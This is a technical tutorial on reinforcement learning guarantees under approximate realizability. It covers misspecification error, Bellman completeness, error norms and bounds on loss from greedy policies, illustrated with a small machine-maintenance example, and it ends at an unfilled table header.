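# Reinforcement learning guarantees when the value function is only approximately in the model class

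## Value functions, function classes and the realizability assumption

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Examples include steering a robot and choosing successive treatments for a patient. Many algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the expected total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The learner can then choose the action with the highest value.

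In a small problem, the learner can keep a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. Twenty on-off sensors can produce more than a million situations, so in larger problems the learner instead searches a restricted family of functions, such as weighted sums of a few measurements or neural networks of a fixed shape. Most theorems about such learners assume realizability, meaning that the family contains the true value function exactly.

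The realizability assumption makes proofs tractable, but it is usually false. A function class small enough to learn from a modest amount of data contains only a small fraction of all possible functions, and its designer has to choose it without knowing the true value function. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) observe in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* that realizability rarely holds in practice and that the size of the violation is largely unknown. Steier (2025) warns practitioners in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* against applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary features from a deep network, because such features violate the assumption and the resulting guarantee creates unwarranted confidence.

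### Decisions, values and the Bellman operator

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon. Other work drops the discount and ends each episode after H steps. H then takes the place of 1/(1−γ), and each step has its own value function.

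In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken, and the discount factor is γ = 0.8. While the machine works, its operator can run it hard, which earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of breaking it, or gently, which earns 0.5 and never breaks it. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use a one-action version of this process in a lower-bound proof in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Their good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays in it with probability p, so its value is 1/(1 − γp).

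A policy π chooses an action in each state. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from following π from s onward. Under the policy "always run hard", a working machine has value 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1.67. The optimal value function Q*(s, a) is the highest Q^π(s, a) that any policy attains, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over the actions in s. The best policy here always runs the machine gently and has value 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5. Running the machine hard for one step and gently afterwards has value 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.

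| State and action | Reward | Next state | Q^π, always hard | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, hard | 1 | working or broken, ½ each | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Working, gentle | 0.5 | working | 1.83 | 2.50 |
| Broken, either | 0 | broken | 0 | 0 |

The Bellman operator T turns any guess f about values into a revised guess by looking one step ahead:

(T f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average, over next states s′, of the largest f(s′, a′).

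Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. If two functions differ by at most some amount everywhere, their images under T differ by at most γ times that amount. Value iteration, which applies T repeatedly, therefore converges to Q* from any starting point. On the working machine, starting from zero gives 1 for hard and 0.5 for gentle, then 1.4 and 1.3, then 1.56 and 1.62. The greedy policy for a guess takes the action with the highest guessed value in each state. It runs the machine hard after the first two rounds and switches to the optimal action after the third, when the guesses are still well below the true values of 2 and 2.5. A learner can thus act optimally on inaccurate values, as long as the errors don't change the ranking of the actions.

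A function class is the set of functions from which the learner chooses its estimate of the value function. In a linear class, the designer supplies a vector of d features for each state and action, and each candidate function is a weighted sum of those features. For the machine, two features are enough. The first is 1 when the machine works and otherwise 0, and the second is 1 when the machine works and runs gently and otherwise 0. Weights of 2 and 0.5 then reproduce Q* exactly, so realizability holds.

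If we delete the feature for gentle running, every function left in the class assigns both actions the same value. The closest one assigns 2.25, which differs from Q* by 0.25 on each action. This distance from Q* to the nearest function in the class is the misspecification error ε, measured here as the largest pointwise error. Other ways of measuring distance lead to different assumptions, as does measuring errors in T's output rather than in Q* itself. The reduced class also cannot rank the two actions, and an operator who breaks the tie in favour of running hard loses 2.5 − 1.67 = 0.83, more than three times ε.

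### Three kinds of access, and two ways to count

In online learning, the learner acts in the real process one episode at a time and sees only the results of its own actions, so it must find a way to reach a rare state before it can learn about it. A generative model removes this obstacle by simulating a next state for any state and action the learner chooses, any number of times. In offline learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset recorded under someone else's policy and cannot collect more. If the machine's former operator always ran it hard, the dataset has no examples of running it gently.

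Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance η of the optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that for problems with S states, A actions and no other structure, every algorithm needs on the order of S × A / ((1−γ)³η²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, even with a generative model. In the example with twenty sensors, which has about a million states and two actions, this is about two trillion samples before constants when γ = 0.99, values range up to 100 and the tolerance is 1. Function classes are meant to replace S × A in that expression with something smaller, such as the number of features or the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

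Online learning has a second measure, regret, which charges the learner for what it loses while it is still learning. If the learner follows policy πₖ in episode k, starting from state sₖ, its regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ) ].

The two measures are related because the expected shortfall of a policy chosen uniformly at random from the K policies equals the expected regret divided by K. Regret that grows like √K therefore yields a policy whose expected shortfall shrinks like 1/√K.

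### The form of a guarantee under misspecification

When the target lies outside the class, a typical guarantee has the form

error ≤ (approximation factor × ε) + statistical term.

The statistical term comes from having a finite number of noisy samples. It commonly shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. The approximation factor describes the effect of the mismatch between the class and the target. Amortila and colleagues define it as the learner's error divided by the error of the best function in the class, as the amount of data goes to infinity. A factor of 1 means that the learner gets as close to the target as any function in the class. Known bounds for reinforcement learning often have much larger factors, which can grow with the horizon, with gaps in the data, or with the square root of the number of features.

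More data cannot remove the approximation term while the class stays fixed. A learner confined to the one-feature class for the machine will be wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere, however many observations it has. In a regret bound, the same bias usually appears as a term proportional to K × ε, so the bound on average loss per episode levels off above zero. The designer can shrink ε by enlarging the class, although this increases the statistical term. This trade-off is familiar from statistics, but in reinforcement learning the factor multiplying ε may make the bound useless even when ε is small. For example, if the factor is 100 and ε is 1% of the value range, the bound allows an error as large as the whole range.

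### What supervised learning gets without realizability

The factor is harmless in supervised learning, which fits a function to examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace this to one fact. If a fixed candidate function has a loss between 0 and 1 on each example, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss on n independent examples is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its expected loss. Replacing log(2/δ) with log(2|F|/δ) gives a margin, Δ, that holds for every function in a finite class F at once.

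The learner picks the function with the smallest loss on the sample. Its true loss is at most Δ above its sample loss. That sample loss is no higher than the sample loss of the best function in the class, which is at most Δ above the best function's true loss. The chosen function's true loss is therefore within 2Δ of the best in the class. With a million candidates, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, 2Δ is about 0.06; with a million examples it is about 0.006. Theorists call this guarantee agnostic because it doesn't require the class to contain the true function. Amortila and colleagues note that for linear regression, least squares attains an approximation factor of exactly 1, with error measured as a root-mean-square average over the distribution that produced the data.

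Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describe realizability as the minimal assumption behind all methods that approximate value functions, and point out that it is already stronger than what supervised learning needs. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that realizability is still not enough by itself, because some problems satisfy it but have no sample-efficient algorithm.

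### The learner's policy changes which states matter

A regression guarantee bounds average error over the distribution that produced the training data, and future inputs come from that same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the distribution changes when the policy changes. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, a doctor sees how patients respond to the treatments prescribed, but not how they would have responded to the others.

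When time is weighted by the discount factor, the machine spends one third of its time working and two thirds broken if it starts out working and always runs hard, whereas it works all the time if it always runs gently. A function fitted to the hard-running log can have zero average error on that log and still give an arbitrary value for gentle running, the one number that determines the optimal decision. Small average error on old data is weak evidence of accuracy under a new policy unless the data cover the states and actions that the new policy visits. Many theorems therefore measure ε by the largest pointwise error, which bounds the error at every state and action but is far harder to keep small.

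Better exploration does not fully solve the problem. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) construct problems in which linear features approximate the value functions with a small error, yet every learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon. This holds even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities in advance. If the data distribution were fixed, polynomially many samples would suffice under the same assumptions. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the learner not knowing under which distribution it should make its error small.

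### The learner's regression targets depend on its own estimates

Supervised learning examples include their target values, but no observation in reinforcement learning gives us Q*(s, a) directly. Many algorithms therefore construct a target by adding the observed reward to γ times their current estimate for the next state. Fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of this approach, fits a function to those targets, recomputes the targets with the new function, and repeats.

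When the algorithm runs on the machine with the one-feature class and unlimited data, split evenly between the two actions, a current estimate of m for a working machine gives average targets of 1 + 0.4m for hard running and 0.5 + 0.8m for gentle running. Least squares returns their mean, 0.75 + 0.6m, so the iteration converges to m = 1.875. Ordinary regression on the true values, 2 and 2.5, would return 2.25. The largest error is therefore 0.625 instead of 0.25, an approximation factor of 2.5. The increase comes not from sampling noise but from fitting targets that the class cannot represent and then using each fit to compute the next round's targets.

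The error can grow without bound even when ε is zero. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result of John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that fitted Q-iteration for evaluating a fixed policy can diverge with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-feature linear class that contains the true value function. This can happen in a chain of two states, where the first state leads to the second and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. Let the single feature equal 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, with equal data on both. If the current weight w is nonzero, the target in both states is 2γw. The class does not contain this constant function, so least squares can only approximate it, and returns a new weight of 1.2γw. For γ = 0.9, the weight grows by 8% a round, or roughly tenfold every thirty rounds.

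Replacing the iteration with a search for the function that best fits its own targets gives wrong answers if the fit is measured by squared loss on a single set of recorded transitions. After a hard step the machine either survives or breaks, so the target for Q* is 3 or 1, while Q* predicts the average, 2. Its squared error is therefore 1 for a hard step, and it is 0 for gentle running. A function that values both actions at 1.25 has average squared errors of about 0.31 and 0.06, so it has a lower loss than the correct Q*. This happens because the random next state adds a variance to the loss that depends on the candidate function. In ordinary regression, label noise adds the same amount to every candidate's loss, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

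In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action, which makes an unbiased comparison possible but requires a simulator. A learner with only logged data has to estimate the variance by fitting another function, which requires another assumption about what a function class contains.

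## Different meanings of approximate realizability

The phrase "realizable up to an error ε" doesn't specify what the class must approximate or which norm measures the error. The target may be Q* alone, the value of every policy, the output of the Bellman operator, or the process itself. The norm determines how a function of errors is reduced to one number. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier studies used the term "misspecification" while bounding different kinds of error. A guarantee that holds for ε = 0.1 under one choice of target and norm may be false under another.

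Below, F is the function class, and ‖g‖∞ is the largest absolute value of g over all states and actions.

### What the class has to approximate

The least demanding of these conditions concerns Q* alone:

ε = min over f in F of ‖f − Q*‖∞.

One good function in the class is enough. A stronger condition covers the values of all policies, with a possibly different function for each:

ε = max over π of min over f in F of ‖f − Q^π‖∞.

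This condition suits policy iteration because the functions that algorithm estimates are always the values of actual policies. It estimates the value of its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats.

Fitted Q-iteration has other targets. It regresses on T f, where f is its latest estimate, and f need not be the value of any policy. The designer can't know in advance which estimates will come up, so the usual condition covers all of them:

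inherent Bellman error = max over f in F of min over g in F of ‖g − T f‖∞.

Bellman completeness means that this error is zero. The two-state process on which fitted Q-iteration diverges satisfies the Q* condition exactly but violates completeness. In episodic problems each step has its own class, so f ranges over the class for step t+1 and g over the class for step t. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) also restricts the weights of a linear class to keep its values within a fixed bound. Without such a bound the maximum is usually infinite, because doubling the weights of f doubles the part of the error that comes from the transitions.

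The remaining target is the process itself. Here the class contains candidate models, each with its own transition probabilities P̂ and rewards r̂, and the condition is that some model in the class satisfies, for every s and a,

TV( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ ε and |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ ε.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The most studied model class is the linear MDP. It has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, and it requires an unknown vector ψ(s′) for each next state and an unknown vector θ such that

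P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ.

Many authors call the same structure a low-rank MDP. Jiang and Xie reserve "linear MDP" for the case where the learner knows the features.

The machine example from the previous section shows how much these errors can differ. Its one-feature class assigns both actions the value m when the machine works and 0 when it is broken. The parameter m ranges from 0 to 5, the largest possible discounted return when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.8.

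- The distance to Q* is 0.25, as before.
- A policy worth v in the working state has values 1 + 0.4v for hard running and 0.5 + 0.8v for gentle running. Since v lies between 1.67 and 2.5, these differ by at most 0.5, so the error over all policies is also 0.25.
- The inherent Bellman error is 0.75. The function with m = 5 belongs to the class although no policy earns that much, and its backup (its image under T) is 3 for hard and 4.5 for gentle.
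- Some theorems require F to approximate the backup of every bounded function, whether or not F contains it. A function that gives the broken state a value of 5 has a backup of 4 there, and the class offers only 0, so this error is at least 4.

### Which conditions imply which

A linear MDP satisfies both completeness and the all-policy condition exactly. Substituting its two equations into the Bellman operator gives

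(T f)(s, a) = φ(s, a) · [ θ + γ Σ ψ(s′) × the largest f(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states. The bracket doesn't depend on s or a, so T f is linear in the features for any f at all, including functions outside the class. Replacing the largest value with the average under a policy π gives the same conclusion for Q^π.

Completeness requires much less of the process than a linear MDP does. Zanette and colleagues show that in a complete linear class the rewards must be linear, which follows from applying T to the zero function. But the transitions need to act linearly only on value functions that come from the class. The machine's two-feature class is an example. It can give the two working actions any pair of values, and every backup leaves the broken state at zero, so the class is complete and also contains every Q^π. The process is still not a linear MDP with these features, because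 the broken state's zero feature vector would make the probability of moving to any next state zero.

Adding a third feature for the broken state would fix this small case, but Zanette and colleagues give an example in which the number of missing features has no limit. An agent starts in the middle of a row with N states on each side and can move left, move right or stay. Only an unbroken run to either end earns a reward. One feature marks the next move of a run to the right, and another marks the next move of a run to the left. These two features can represent every Q^π, because all other moves have zero value under any policy. They also satisfy completeness. But a linear MDP with d features allows a transition matrix of rank at most d, and the policy that always stays has the identity matrix as its transition matrix, whose rank grows with N.

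Completeness and the all-policy condition don't imply each other either. A class can be complete but fail the all-policy condition, as in a process that starts in one of two corridors, A or B, and never crosses to the other. There is one action per step until the end, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. The features are the same in both corridors. Any backup takes the better final action, which has the same value in A as in B, so the class is complete. But a policy that chooses action 1 in A and action 0 in B has value 1 in A and 0 in B. Because the features are the same, the class can assign only one value to both corridors, and the best choice, ½, has an error of ½.

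For the other direction, Zanette and colleagues use a chain in which every reward is zero and both actions lead to the same next state. The single feature is +1 for one action and −1 for the other. Every policy has value zero, and the class contains the zero function. But with weight 1, the maximum value in each state is 1, so the backup is 1 for both actions. The class can only give the two actions opposite values, w and −w, so its error is at least 1 for any w. If values may range from −1 to 1, this is no better than approximating the backup by zero. Zanette and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm should depend on the representation, with approximate value iteration for a complete class and approximate policy iteration when all policies have linear values.

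Both conditions imply that the class contains Q*, at least in the limit. The all-policy condition implies this because Q* is the value function of an optimal policy. For completeness, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) gives a short argument for finite classes. Completeness keeps the sequence f, T f, T² f and so on in the class for any f in the class. Each application of T brings a function closer to Q*, so the sequence can't repeat a function before it reaches Q*, and a finite class must therefore contain Q*. An infinite class may only contain functions arbitrarily close to Q*.

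Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, discuss Bellman restricted closedness, a condition that lies between completeness and the linear MDP. It requires T^π f to lie in F for every f in F and every π in some set of policies, where T^π is the Bellman operator that averages over the actions of π at the next state instead of taking the largest value. When the set contains all policies, the condition is strictly stronger than completeness, and it is equivalent to a linear MDP if every state has at least two actions with different feature vectors. To see why, suppose two policies differ only at one next state s′, where they choose actions with different features, and suppose f gives those actions values differing by c. The two backups of f then differ by γ × P(s′ | s, a) × c. If both backups are linear in φ(s, a), so is their difference,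 and therefore so is P(s′ | s, a). Some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" for this stronger condition.

Completeness does imply closedness for policies that are greedy for some linear function. The policy in the two-corridor example isn't greedy for any linear function, because no function in the class can distinguish A from B. Golowich and Moitra warn that the implication may not hold even approximately when the inherent Bellman error is small but positive. A tiny change in the features can switch the greedy action, which changes the next feature vector. Adding random noise of size σ to the policy's weights smooths out these switches. Golowich and Moitra prove that the closedness error is then at most of order ε × (d² + d^1.5/σ), up to logarithmic factors and the size of the weights in f.

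The other implications also hold approximately, but the error can grow. If the inherent Bellman error is ε, repeatedly replacing a function by the class member nearest to its backup leads to a function within ε/(1−γ) of Q*. With a finite horizon, the bound is Hε. If a linear model is within ε of the true transitions and rewards, and the class has room for the resulting weights, the inherent Bellman error is at most ε/(1−γ), and the distance to Q* is at most ε/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last bound is 100, the whole range of values. A learner that plans with the model can have an error of this order. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100, but its value is only about 50 under a model that keeps the process there with probability 0.99.

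### Why a larger class can be worse

Enlarging F can't increase the distance from F to Q*, because the minimum runs over more functions. The same holds for the all-policy condition. The inherent Bellman error, however, can rise or fall, because a larger class contains more functions for matching each backup but also adds backups to match.

In the machine example, the class containing only Q* has zero inherent Bellman error because T Q* = Q*. Adding the zero function, the usual starting point for value iteration, raises this error to 1, while the distance from the class to Q* stays at zero. The error rises because the zero function's backup is 1 for hard running and 0.5 for gentle running, which differs from the zero function by 1 and from Q* by 2.

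The addition also makes fitted Q-iteration fail. Suppose the algorithm starts from the zero function with unlimited data, split evenly between the two actions. The zero function has a mean squared distance of 0.625 from the targets, compared with 2.5 for Q*, so the regression returns the zero function. Every later round does the same, and the algorithm never finds Q*, even though Q* is one of only two candidates.

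Adding the right functions restores approximate completeness. If the class also contains the first k backups of the zero function, its inherent Bellman error is at most 0.8^k, so 21 extra functions bring it below 0.01. Jiang and Xie describe a general version of this method for a designer who knows a set of candidate models that includes the true one. The designer adds the backup of every function under every candidate model and repeats this about as many times as the effective horizon. The resulting class is approximately complete and moderately larger.

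Adding a feature to a linear class can increase the inherent Bellman error, just as adding a single function to a class can. In the zero-reward chain, a linear class with no features is complete and contains only the zero function, which equals Q*. Adding the feature with values +1 and −1 raises the inherent Bellman error from 0 to 1. Chen and Jiang characterize completeness for classes that divide the states into groups and give each action one value per group. Such a class is complete exactly when any two states in a group have the same reward for each action and the same probability of moving to each group, a property known as bisimulation. If the groups are split by weather, for example, they must also separate states with different probabilities for tomorrow's weather, even if the weather doesn't affect reward.

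In *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish realizability-type assumptions, which have one target, from completeness-type assumptions, which have one target for every function in another class. They argue that completeness-type assumptions can become impractical without prior knowledge. If approximating one unknown target takes a class of about e^C functions, approximating e^C separate targets may take a class of about e^(e^C). Sample bounds grow with the logarithm of the class size, which would then be about e^C instead of C.

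The argument is much weaker when the designer has a class M of candidate models that contains the true process. Chen and Jiang put the optimal value function of every model into F, and the backup of every such function under every model into a separate class G. The true Q* is then in F, and the true backup of every function in F is in G. G has at most |M|² members, so a million models give at most 10¹² backups, and the natural logarithm of the class size at most doubles, from about 14 to 28. Using two classes also separates the two effects of enlargement, since enlarging G can only improve the match to the backups of F. The construction still assumes that M contains the true process, which is itself a form of realizability.

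### How the error is measured

The errors so far are all largest pointwise errors. They give the most information about states outside the data, because when they are small, the best function in the class is close to its target everywhere. The function the learner picks may still be far from the target in places, because a log of hard running doesn't determine the value of gentle running, even when the class contains Q*.

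Other analyses average the error over the data. Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the dataset. Chen and Jiang measure violations of realizability and completeness by

min over f in F of E_μ[(f − T f)²] and max over f in F of min over g in G of E_μ[(g − T f)²],

where E_μ is the average over μ and G = F for fitted Q-iteration. Their first formula compares f with its own backup rather than with Q*. Zero error implies f = Q* if μ includes every state and action, but not otherwise. Suppose the machine's log contains only hard running, and let f be 1.67 for hard running and 0 for gentle running. Every recorded pair then agrees with its backup, so a class containing only this f counts as realizable, although its greedy policy always runs the machine hard and loses 0.83. The error gets in through the maximum in T, which compares actions at the next state whether or not the log contains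 them.

The average error can also be small when the error at a rare pair is large. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, a pair that makes up one millionth of the data can have an error of 10. Coverage limits how much larger the average error can be under a new policy. If the policy visits no pair more than C times as often as the data contain it, the root-mean-square error under the policy is at most √C times the error on the data. With C = 25, an error of 0.02 on the data allows at most 0.1 under the policy. When the policy runs gently and the log records hard running, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

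A third way is to count errors only where policies can go. Li and Yang require that for every function V of the state with values between 0 and H, the class contains an f such that

max over π of E_π |f(s, a) − r(s, a) − E[V(s′)]|^β ≤ ζ^β for β = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

E_π averages over the pairs that π visits during an episode, and ζ replaces ε. The condition for β = 4 implies the other three, and it limits errors at rare pairs much more tightly than an ordinary average would. If ζ = 0.01 and no policy spends more than one step in 10,000 at a particular pair, the condition for β = 1 alone would allow an error of at most 100 there, whereas the condition for β = 4 allows at most 0.1. The error can be arbitrarily large at pairs that no policy can reach, but this does not affect an online learner's targets, because a backup at a reachable pair involves only reachable next states.

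Li and Yang's condition is, as they say, strictly weaker than its pointwise version, but only because of the norm used to measure error. Its target is more demanding than that of Bellman completeness because it includes the backup of every bounded V, not just of functions in F. The machine's one-feature class still violates the condition badly at the broken state, because running the machine hard leads there.

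Mao and colleagues distinguish two exact requirements based on reachability. The first requires the class to match its target at every state-action pair that any policy can reach, including policies that change over time. The second requires a match only at the pairs that one given policy reaches. If that policy always runs a working machine gently, the second requirement covers only that pair, and the class can assign any value to running the machine hard. This is enough to confirm the value of the given policy, but not to compare it with running the machine hard.

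A pointwise bound implies a bound of the same size under both kinds of average. A bound over all policies also holds on data that those policies generated. Extending a bound on the data to all policies requires coverage and multiplies the bound by √C.

The table omits conditions that scale the allowed error to the gap between actions and conditions that require approximating only a good policy. In the table, "min f" and "max f" run over F, "min g" runs over the class that has to match the backups, and PV is the expected value of V(s′).

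| Condition | Formula for the error | Norm | What a small error fails to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Q* | min f ‖f − Q*‖∞ | Largest pointwise | Regression targets far outside the class |
| Approximate Q^π for all policies | max π, min f ‖f − Q^π‖∞ | Largest pointwise | Large backup errors for functions that are no policy's value |
| Inherent Bellman error | max f, min g ‖g − T f‖∞ | Largest pointwise | Policies with values far outside the class; a larger error after adding functions |
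| Closedness under all policies | max π, max f, min g ‖g − T^π f‖∞ | Largest pointwise | Nonlinear transitions into states whose actions share one feature vector |
| Approximate model | TV(P̂, P) ≤ ε and \|r̂ − r\| ≤ ε at every pair | Largest pointwise, with TV for transitions | Value errors of order ε/(1−γ)² |
| Realizability on the data | min f E_μ[(f − T f)²] | Mean squared, on the data | Wrong values, even on the data, when actions are missing |
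| Completeness on the data | max f, min g E_μ[(g − T f)²] | Mean squared, on the data | Any backup error at pairs missing from the data |
| Backup error on reachable pairs | max V, min f, max π E_π\|f − r − PV\|^β, with β up to 4 | Average over each policy's visits | Any error at unreachable pairs; larger errors at rare ones |

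## How approximation error becomes lost reward

An error in a value estimate reduces reward only when it changes the learner's action. The same error can then cause a worse action at every later step, so the total loss depends on the horizon as well as on ε. Repeated fitting can increase the loss further because each round starts from the previous round's errors.

### The loss from acting greedily

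Suppose a learner has an estimate V̂ of the optimal state values that is within ε of V* in every state. It also knows the rewards and transition probabilities, so it can look one step ahead and take the action with the largest r(s, a) + γ × the average of V̂(s′). Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that this greedy policy π satisfies, in every state,

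V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

Their bound is tighter by a factor of γ than one Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987. For the proof, let z be the state with the largest loss, L. Let a be an optimal action in z and b the greedy action, and let E_a[V] be the average of V over the states that follow a.

1. The learner prefers b, so r(z, a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[V̂].
2. V̂ is at least V* − ε on the left and at most V* + ε on the right. Therefore r(z, a) + γE_a[V*] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[V*] + 2γε.
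3. The left side is now V*(z). Subtracting V^π(z) = r(z, b) + γE_b[V^π] from both sides gives L ≤ 2γε + γE_b[V* − V^π].
4. No state loses more than L, so L ≤ 2γε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

If the learner estimates Q* instead of V*, it compares actions directly and its error is not discounted, so the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ). If it estimates V* and looks ahead using reward estimates that are off by up to α, the state-value bound grows by 2α/(1−γ).

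A two-state process reaches the bound exactly. In state 1, "stay" gives reward 0 and leads back to state 1, while "leave" gives reward c = 2γε/(1−γ) and leads to state 2, where the process remains with no further reward. Leaving at once is optimal, so V* is c in state 1 and 0 in state 2. If the estimate is too high by ε in state 1 and too low by ε in state 2, staying appears to be worth γ(c + ε) and leaving c − γε, which are equal for this c. A learner that breaks the tie in favour of staying never receives c. With a slightly smaller c, staying would look strictly better, so a better tie-breaking rule would not improve the bound.

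With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, c is 1.98. An error of about half a percent of the optimal value makes the learner lose all of that value. This happens because the learner delays forever, even though each step of delay reduces the value by only (1−γ)c, or about 0.02.

A small loss in discounted reward can also mean complete failure at the task. Singh and Yee point out that with a low discount factor, a policy that reaches a distant goal may be worth hardly more than one that never reaches it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now is worth less than 0.00003 today, so a value error of 0.0001 can hide it.

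### Adding up the loss along a trajectory

The same result follows from adding up the cost of each wrong action. In an episode of H steps, let the learner's estimates be within ε of Q* at every step, and let a be its greedy action in state s at step h. Its loss from there on splits into two parts:

V*ₕ(s) − V^πₕ(s) = [V*ₕ(s) − Q*ₕ(s, a)] + E[V*ₕ₊₁(s′) − V^πₕ₊₁(s′)].

The bracket is the reward lost by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. The remaining term is the loss from the next state on, which splits in the same way. After H substitutions only the brackets remain, so the total loss is their expected sum along the learner's trajectory. The learner prefers a to the best action only if the errors in their two estimated values add up to at least the difference in their true values. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so each bracket is at most 2ε and the total loss is at most 2Hε.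 With discounting, the weights 1, γ, γ², ... sum to 1/(1−γ), so the bound is again 2ε/(1−γ).

The bound is loose when the learner doesn't lose the full 2ε on every step. In the machine example, the one-feature class is off by 0.25 on each action, so the bound is 2 × 0.25/0.2 = 2.5. Running the machine hard loses 0.5 per step, the full 2ε, but only while the machine works. Because it soon breaks, it works for only 1.67 discounted steps instead of 5, and the total loss is 0.83. In states where the best action's value exceeds the others' by more than 2ε, the learner chooses correctly and the error causes no loss.

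### Value error and Bellman residual

The distance from f to Q* is hard to check, because nobody knows Q*. The Bellman residual f − T f doesn't involve Q*, and a learner with a simulator can estimate it. Each of the two errors limits the other. Since T Q* = Q*,

f − T f = (f − Q*) + (T Q* − T f).

T shrinks differences by a factor of γ, so the last term is at most γ‖f − Q*‖∞, and

‖f − T f‖∞ ≤ (1+γ) ‖f − Q*‖∞.

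Writing f − Q* as (f − T f) + (T f − T Q*) gives ‖f − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖f − T f‖∞ + γ‖f − Q*‖∞, which rearranges to

‖f − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖f − T f‖∞ / (1−γ).

The residual is always less than twice the value error, but the value error can be 1/(1−γ) times the residual. For example, a single state that leads back to itself with zero reward has a true value of 0. If f is 1 there and γ = 0.99, the residual is only 0.01, while the value error is 1.

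Combining this conversion with the greedy bound gives a loss of up to 2‖f − T f‖∞/(1−γ)², or 200 for a residual of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. This is far too pessimistic. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives the bound

loss ≤ 2‖f − T f‖∞/(1−γ),

which is 2 in the same case. For the greedy policy π, T f = T^π f. The conversion argument therefore works for T^π as well, and f is within ‖f − T f‖∞/(1−γ) of both Q* and Q^π. The greedy action has at least as high an f as the optimal one, so the loss is at most the sum of these two distances.

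The shorter bound reflects a cancellation that Jiang and Xie call Bellman error telescoping. If we add up the discounted residuals along a trajectory, using observed rewards and next states, we get

Σ γ^t [ f(sₜ, aₜ) − rₜ − γ f(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ] = f(s₀, a₀) − Σ γ^t rₜ.

Every later value of f appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel, leaving only the initial estimate and the rewards. Averaging over trajectories of π shows that f's error in predicting π's return is exactly 1/(1−γ) times the average residual over the states and actions π visits. Positive and negative residuals can offset each other in this average.

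If the residual is at most ε at each step of an H-step episode, the loss is at most 2Hε. Converting the residuals to value errors first gives a looser bound. The value error is at most Hε at the first step, (H−1)ε at the second and so on, and each step adds at most twice its error to the loss, for a total of H(H+1)ε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is 2 and the second is 101.

### Errors in successive rounds of fitting

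Fitted value iteration is the state-value counterpart of fitted Q-iteration, and its round k fits a function Vₖ₊₁ to the backup T Vₖ. Let ε now be the largest difference, over all states and rounds, between a backup and its fit. If Vₖ is within Eₖ of V*, its backup is within γEₖ, and the fit adds at most ε:

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ γEₖ + ε.

After three rounds the error is at most γ³E₀ + γ²ε + γε + ε. The starting error fades, and the fresh errors add up to at most ε/(1−γ). The greedy bound then multiplies this by 2γ/(1−γ), so in the limit

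loss ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the value error is at most 1, but the bound on the loss is 198. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

The table shows how the errors develop in the machine example during the earlier run of fitted Q-iteration, which used the one-feature class and started from zero. The broken state causes no error.

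| Round | Targets (hard, gentle) | Fitted value | Fresh error | Distance to Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
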